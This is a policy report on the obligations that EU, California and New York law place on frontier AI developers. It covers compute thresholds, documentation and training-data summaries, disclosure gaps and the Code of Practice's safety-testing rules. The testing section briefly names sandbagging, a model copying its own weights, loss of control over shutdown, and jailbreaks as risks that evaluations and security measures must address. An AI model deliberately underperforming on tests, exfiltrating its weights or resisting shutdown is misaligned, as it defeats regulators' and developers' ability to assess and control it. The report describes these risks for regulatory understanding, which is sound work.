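# Binding duties on frontier AI developers: documentation, safety evaluation and penalties

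## Who is bound, by which laws, and since when

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and several Chinese firms. For years these companies decided for themselves what to test before a release and what to tell the public about it, but legislators have since written parts of that work into law. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

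The three laws cover largely the same subjects (safety documents, risk assessments and incident reports), but they differ in which companies they bind and in how much a regulator can do about a breach.

### What turns a promise into an obligation

Most of the large developers had already made promises on these subjects. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a set of written rules for assessing severe risks and deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. As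 written, this last promise is stricter than anything in SB 53. But several signatories had published no framework when the Paris summit opened, and no government had the power to demand one.

An enforceable obligation needs four things: a legal duty definite enough for a company to breach, a public body responsible for checking compliance, a way for that body to get evidence without relying on the company's goodwill, and a penalty for proven breaches. The Seoul commitments included a version of the duty but lacked the other three.

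In the EU, the AI Act has bound AI model providers since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate or fine them until August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The office's capacity is also a concern. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

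### Prescribing an action, a result or a way of managing risk

What a regulator can do with such powers depends on how the legislature wrote the duty. In their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*, the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sorted rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. A rule can require a specific action, such as installing a valve or running a test. It can require a result, such as keeping emissions below a limit, and let the company choose the method. Or it can require the company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer called this last approach management-based regulation and drew their examples from food safety, industrial accidents and pollution.

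The case for having companies plan their own safety measures rests on who holds the information. Legislators can sensibly prescribe actions when companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all, or results when a regulator can measure them. When companies differ and outcomes are hard to measure, the companies know most about where the danger lies, and legislators do better to leave the planning to them. Frontier AI fits that description rather well, because tests go out of date within months and the outcome of most concern is a rare catastrophe, which inspectors cannot measure by routine sampling. The weakness is that each company drafts its own standard, so one that would rather not find a risk can write a plan that never looks for it.

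The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that the model contributes, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or escape from control, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of property damage. The company chooses its own thresholds, but failing to comply with its framework is a violation, and the attorney general can sue over it. A precise framework therefore exposes the company to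 more liability than a vague one.

California adopted this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates on operations and rely on transparency and reporting. The legislature also removed independent safety audits from the bill, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York's text now follows California's almost clause by clause. One small difference is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe how they approach it.

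The AI Act is also management-based, but it adds an outside standard. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Commission judges what is adequate, subject to the EU courts, so it can find that a company followed its own framework and still fell short. California's attorney general has much less room to reach that finding, because the state's law sets no minimum level of safety.

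All three laws also require specific actions, such as publishing a summary or filing a report within a set number of hours. These duties are the easiest to enforce because a regulator can check whether the document exists. The AI Office's early conduct is consistent with this. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, included a batch to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

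### Which companies fall under which law

The AI Act binds providers, meaning anyone who develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the rough threshold for counting as general-purpose at 10^23 operations of training compute, for models that can generate language, images or video. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

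The heavier duties begin at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than that has "high-impact capabilities", and so systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

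California sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward) count towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must have a framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state summaries on the risks of internal use.

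New York now uses the same thresholds as California. The original RAISE Act defined large developers by compute, but the 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has two provisions that California's law lacks. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also bars a large frontier developer from doing any of those things unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contact persons. Filing it involves no safety review, so the requirement works more like a company register than a licence.

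Suppose a company with 150 million dollars in yearly revenue trains a model on 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of the rated speed. The cluster then performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of that length uses roughly 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the company sells the model in Europe, the model counts as having systemic risk and the company has the full set of EU duties, but the company is not a frontier developer under California or New York law.

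If the same company then uses the same cluster for another 210 days of reinforcement learning, its total rises to about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and it becomes a frontier developer in both states without having started a new model. It must now publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it still isn't a large frontier developer, and the civil penalties in both statutes apply only to those. Of the four elements, this company has a duty and a state office that receives its reports, but it faces no fine.

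| Hypothetical developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 and, with a link to New York, the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^25 operations, $150 million revenue, sells in the EU | Model with systemic risk | Outside |
| 1.04 × 10^26 operations, $150 million revenue, sells in the EU | Model with systemic risk | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion revenue, uses the model only inside its US offices | Outside until it places the model on the EU market | Large frontier developer, full duties |
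| 5 × 10^24 operations, $5 billion revenue, sells in the EU | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Outside |

Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. If a cheaper training method yields a risky model at 5 × 10^25 operations, the Act covers it and the states do not; at 5 × 10^24, the Commission has to identify the model and designate it. California's legislators seem to have recognized the problem, since they wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

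*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about enforcement. They argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. A developer that undercounts its training compute breaks a rule and also drops out of the group to which the rule applies. California's law requires the department to consider verifiability by outsiders in its yearly review, but it does not yet give anyone a tool for verification.

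### When the duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because companies replace their flagship models often, this grace period probably matters most for older models that have public weights and remain in use.

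The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the amending regulation.

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It has no separate grace period for penalties and no transition for older models, though its transparency reports are due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The law may change. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed California's 2024 bill, called for the state to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models still in training or evaluation,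 according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so attempts in Washington to override state AI laws could limit it.

New York took longest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Act is law but not yet in force. When it takes effect, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the filings and write the detailed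 rules, and the attorney general will sue for most penalties.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states its duties briefly and in general terms, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 that spells them out. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance some other way.

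A signatory that follows the Code can cite this as evidence that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose, as MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) reported. Signatories are still bound by those duties, and the Commission can fine them for breaching the Act rather than the Code. The Code is also now slightly less likely to become law. The original Article 56 let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act. The version in force since July 2026 no longer contains that power, but requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

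Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, by the count of Kroet (2025). The European Commission's own list names 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, having accused the rest of overreach. Meta refused altogether and argued that the Code was too restrictive. No Chinese company appeared among the first signatories, as TechInformed pointed out, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the Commission's list either. (The figure of more than 180 signatories, which circulated in August 2026, belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

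Meta and the Chinese developers have the same duties as other developers for any model they place on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider outside the Code must demonstrate compliance through other means, and xAI is in that position for transparency and copyright. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a provider report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. The guidelines add that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Companies can still sign the Code at any time.

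### South Korea and China

South Korea and China also bind frontier developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a compute threshold similar to California's. Operators of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations that also meet conditions on capability and impact must assess and mitigate risks over the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before any fines. China uses no compute threshold. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a Chinese company keeps for internal research. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

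## What developers must write down and publish

The AI Act requires developers to write down far more than they have to publish. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four documentation duties, and only the last one always ends in a public document. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
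- give companies that build AI systems on the model the information they need to understand it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting notices that reserve works from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content.

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the file for companies building on the model. The Commission can amend both lists as the technology changes.

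### The file for the regulator

Annex XI covers a model's purpose and licence, its design and training, its data, and the compute and energy used to develop it. Signatories of the Code of Practice can record all this on the standard *Model Documentation Form*, which indicates which fields are for the AI Office, the national authorities or the companies building on the model. The form has fields for names and dates, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the data, how the company selected and cleaned it, and any steps to detect illegal content or bias. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words.

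The AI Office receives training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude. The form treats data volume and training time in a similar way. The extra precision matters near the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, because 1.2 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 have the same order of magnitude but only the second is close to the threshold. Providers produce these figures themselves. Article 53 lets the Commission set a common method for measuring compute and energy, but where it has not done so, each provider chooses and describes its own method, so two companies could train identical models and report different totals.

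Under the second section of Annex XI, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also document its evaluation strategies and results, its adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and how the system's software components fit together. The Code covers these items in its safety and security chapter.

The company holds this documentation until the AI Office requests it. A request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update the documentation when the model changes, keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market, and protect the records from unintended alteration. An investigator examining a 2026 release in 2031 should therefore be able to read what the company had written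 at the time.

### What companies building on the model receive

The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is shorter. It includes the model's intended tasks, use policy, licence, release date, architecture and size, the maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of its data. It leaves out training compute, energy use and the reasons for design choices. Signatories must supply the information without waiting for a request. They must answer follow-up questions within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional.

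The annex and the Code don't match perfectly. Annex XII includes the number of parameters, but the Code's form gives customers only one of eight ranges, the highest of which is anything above a trillion. A customer could argue that a range doesn't satisfy the annex. Annex XII doesn't list test results, but Article 53 also requires enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A hospital software firm that wants the model's error rate on drug doses would have to rely on that general clause.

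### The exemption for open models

A provider is exempt from both of these duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use. The licence must let others access, use, modify and distribute the model, so one that reserves commercial use to the developer would probably not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

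A file about an open model can still add information about training compute, energy use and data sources, which nobody can simply read off a set of weights. The usual argument for such an exemption is that anyone can inspect an open model, so a file about it would add little. That argument holds better for the architecture and the number of parameters.

### The public summary of training content

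The summary must follow a template that the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page document in three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and data processing, including respect for copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. Providers that keep training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025).

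Much of the template consists of tick boxes. For text, the provider picks one of three size bands: under a billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), up to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. It also ticks the kinds of source it used, such as public datasets, licensed data, its own web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared eleven early filings and found that the size bands no longer distinguished between models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters, were both in the top band. The source boxes were more informative, since OpenAI and Meta reported training on user data while the developers of three open models reported none. But a company that trained mostly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that bought a single small licensed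 dataset, and nobody outside the company checks the answers.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 metrics to grade the summaries. One group of metrics measures transparency, meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The other measures how useful a summary is to someone who wants to act on it, such as an author trying to enforce copyright. The researchers searched up to 12 January 2026 and found five summaries. Four passed, most of them from small open-source teams, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Five months after the duty began, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries using the template.

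By early December 2026 the count had risen to 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that uses the same method. The new total includes summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Among the 64 summaries it has graded, none from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI got more than a C+ on either measure. Every summary from Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to small projects such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

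Part of the rise is probably due to the Commission's new power to fine and its August requests to companies without summaries. Some of it must also come from new releases, since every new model needs a summary. Judging by the grades, the large developers now seem to be publishing about as little as they think the template allows.

### What California and New York make public

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to publish safety material that the AI Act lets them keep in their own files. Neither requires an account of the training data, though a separate California statute, AB 2013, does. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer's report must include a way to contact the company and the model's release date, languages, types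 of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law allows a developer to report that they were not involved at all. The developer can put all of this in a system card, the public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that most large developers already issue.

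Before these laws, companies decided for themselves when to publish a system card. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental release and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026, publishing a report on a frontier model late has been a breach of California law, but developers could still argue that a release was experimental or that a model was not a frontier model. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model. The law also does not count giving a model to others mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, but a public release labelled "experimental" would be hard to fit into that exception.

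Large developers must also review their published safety framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this rule lets a company loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser version and disclose the change weeks later.

Both states let developers redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York, unlike California, requires the state office to agree to that schedule.

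### How publishing a promise makes it enforceable

In 2024, a company that broke its own safety framework risked bad press and perhaps a complaint under general consumer law. SB 53 imposes a duty to publish and follow a framework, and bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company has followed it. Publication fixes the wording on a known date, so employees, journalists and competitors can compare it with what the company does. The attorney general has to prove that the company departed from its own text, which is much easier than proving that a safeguard was necessary or that its absence caused harm.

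Suppose a framework commits the company to having outside biologists test each new model before release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. The company has then failed to comply with its framework. If the release report states that outside experts took part, the company has also made a false statement. The ban on false statements would not apply if the staff who wrote the report had good reason to think that a contractor had finished the tests, because both states exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption covers only statements, so the company would still have failed to follow its framework.

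The company could instead drop the commitment before launch. It would then have to publish a justification for the change, and the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to the justification too.

The AI Act's accuracy rule protects the Commission by allowing fines for providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, as Mondaq explains. A misleading system card would matter under the Act mainly as a sign that the underlying documentation should be checked.

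### How much developers disclose

The most systematic measurement of what developers disclose predates nearly all of this enforcement. In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of the training data to the model's effects after release. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't provide one, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

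The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and it added four companies, two of which came last. Still, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

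Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effects. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers in training.

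Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since more transparent companies may have been more willing to sign. The scores for open models are relevant to the AI Act's exemption. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also publish weights, averaged 30, so an open licence evidently doesn't make up for missing documentation. A high score doesn't guarantee compliance with a specific rule either, since the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries includes four of IBM's Granite models.

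### A system card set against Annex XI

In a hypothetical case, a large developer releases a closed model, one whose weights are not public, in the EU and California in December 2026. The model's system card contains what California requires and otherwise resembles the disclosures in the index, with long sections on test results and little on data or compute. The developer has also published the EU training summary and uses the Code's form.

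| Annex XI item | Public | Companies building on the model | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, restrictions, release date | In the system card | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Usually absent | General description | General description |
| Number of parameters | Usually absent | One of eight ranges | Two significant figures |
| Training methods and design choices | Broad outline at most | No | Description and reasons |
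| Training data | A paragraph in the card; source types and size bands in the summary | Type, origin and curation | Also selection methods, amounts, and checks for illegal content and bias |
| Training compute and duration | Usually absent | No | Compute to two significant figures, duration in days |
| Energy | Usually absent | No | Megawatt-hours |
| Evaluations and adversarial tests (models with systemic risk) | Results, often with thin methods | Only as far as they need to understand the model's limits | Detailed description |

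The card therefore covers the model's purpose and much of its testing. It omits the model's size, compute and energy use, and the training summary only partly fills the gap on data. The company has the missing information in its own records, and the AI Office has it only if it has asked for it. Without the compute figure, readers cannot check whether the company has put itself in the right legal category.

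### Whether documentation makes models safer

A company can fill in every field of the form and still release a dangerous model. It can also write the file to fit decisions it has already made. The index partly supports this complaint, since companies published many test results that outsiders could not reproduce. The index also does not measure safety, so a high score is not evidence of a safer model.

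The main reply to objections against record-keeping duties is that a company has to find something out before it can write it down. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spent two years examining leading model developers. It found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. After the regulator raised this with them, several large developers improved their practices or committed to doing so. This example concerns privacy, and the improvements followed two years of supervision, so it is better evidence for record-keeping backed by an active regulator than for record-keeping alone.

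Records also serve as evidence. To find out whether a company ignored a warning, a regulator needs a record, made at the time, of what the company knew before release. Documentation probably does little for safety if nobody requests it, so how the AI Office uses its new powers matters more than the length of the documentation form.

### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to keep their data and training methods secret. A competitor that learned a leading company's mix of data sources, filtering methods and main design choices could avoid many expensive experiments. Publishing how much compute and data the company used would also show rivals how efficiently it trains its models.

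The AI Act gives different readers different amounts of detail. The most sensitive items go only to authorities, who must keep them confidential under Article 78. Companies building on a model get ranges and general descriptions, and the public gets the training summary, whose size bands are too broad to reveal the training recipe. This addresses much of the objection that disclosure exposes trade secrets, though a company still has to trust officials not to leak its file.

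A summary this vague doesn't help the people it is meant for. A novelist who learns that a model was trained on more than ten trillion tokens from several kinds of source still doesn't know whether her books were among them. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small open-source teams managed to write good summaries, so well-funded companies could too. That is a fair reply to complaints about the workload, but not to concerns about secrecy, because an open-source team has little to hide. IBM's score of 95 is better evidence that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found such companies consistently more transparent than those that sell to consumers.

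In California and New York, the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret. No official approves a redaction before publication, and the public sees only the company's explanation of it. The five-year retention rule lets an attorney general check later whether the redaction was necessary, if something prompts the office to look.

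## Safety evaluations and the assessment of systemic risk

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to find out how dangerous the model is and to act on the result. It sets four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
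- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify how many tests are enough, who should run them or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice addresses these questions in its Safety and Security chapter, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Following the chapter counts as evidence of compliance but does not guarantee it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, the technical standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal.

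The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it. Several of the chapter's exemptions reduce the requirements for models well behind the frontier.

### The framework and the risks it must cover

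A signatory starts by writing a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code's glossary defines as one that goes beyond the industry's best practice. In it, the company sets out its risk tiers and the safeguards planned for each. The company also forecasts when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and sets the points in a model's life at which it will run quick, lighter tests. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template based largely on the Code that any company can copy.

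At least once a year after release, a signatory must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. The review must list every departure from the framework and the reason for it.

The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It draws up a list from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and works out which of them are systemic. Whatever that exercise produces, it must always assess four risks:

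- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example because the model makes it much easier to obtain a weapon;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, such as large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers.

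For each risk, the company writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. Companies' own frameworks have tended to cover fewer risks than this list. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of them concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added sections on manipulation only in 2025.

### Testing the model

For each risk, the company combines evidence from outside the model, such as incident databases and expert interviews, with tests of the model itself. It uses both to model how harm could occur and to estimate its likelihood and severity. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

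The Code sets three quality standards for the main tests. The results must be accurate within the test setting (internal validity), which depends, for example, on using a large enough sample and keeping the answers out of the training data. They must also be a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test (external validity), and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

The company must also make a realistic effort to bring out what the model can do (elicitation). A model often fails a task because its software tools are poor, the prompt is clumsy or it has learned to refuse, and a determined attacker can fix all of these. The company therefore has to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools that ordinary customers will probably connect to it. It must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms.

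A model's score on a safety test can depend heavily on how testers count refusals. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it. Testers can avoid much of the problem by using a version of the model without refusal training. The Code requires access to the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate to the risk and the test.

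The Code also calls for testers with relevant expertise, such as a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field. They need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find software faults that lower scores. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

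### When the company needs an outside evaluator

Besides running internal tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

A company may go without external evaluators if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office will probably need to watch this exception, since a company could make evaluators harder to find by offering poor terms or little time. The requirements to search early and to justify the absence of evaluators in the Model Report limit this tactic.

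The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has no reason to consider unacceptable. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it normally has only for its own models. For example, a smaller, cheaper version of last year's flagship could qualify.

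Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and days later committed to embedded outside evaluators. The Code does not name any particular evaluator, so withholding the model from one institute would not be a breach if another qualified evaluator had tested it. Evidence is needed to judge how independent such evaluators are in practice and how much their results prove.

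### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Before release, the company compares its results with risk tiers it has defined itself. For each of the four mandatory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable.

The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the test, the test understated its abilities, or the safeguards fail. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with that margin included. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

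The Code leaves the choice of safeguards largely open but requires them to withstand deliberate attack, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions). One option is staged access. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to vetted partners to reduce the risk of its use in cybercrime and give defenders time to adapt.

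Security measures must protect the model's weights from theft until the company publishes or deletes them. The company must name the attackers it is defending against, including insiders (among them the model itself, if it tries to copy its own weights) and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. It has to include state intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

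### The Model Report and monitoring after release

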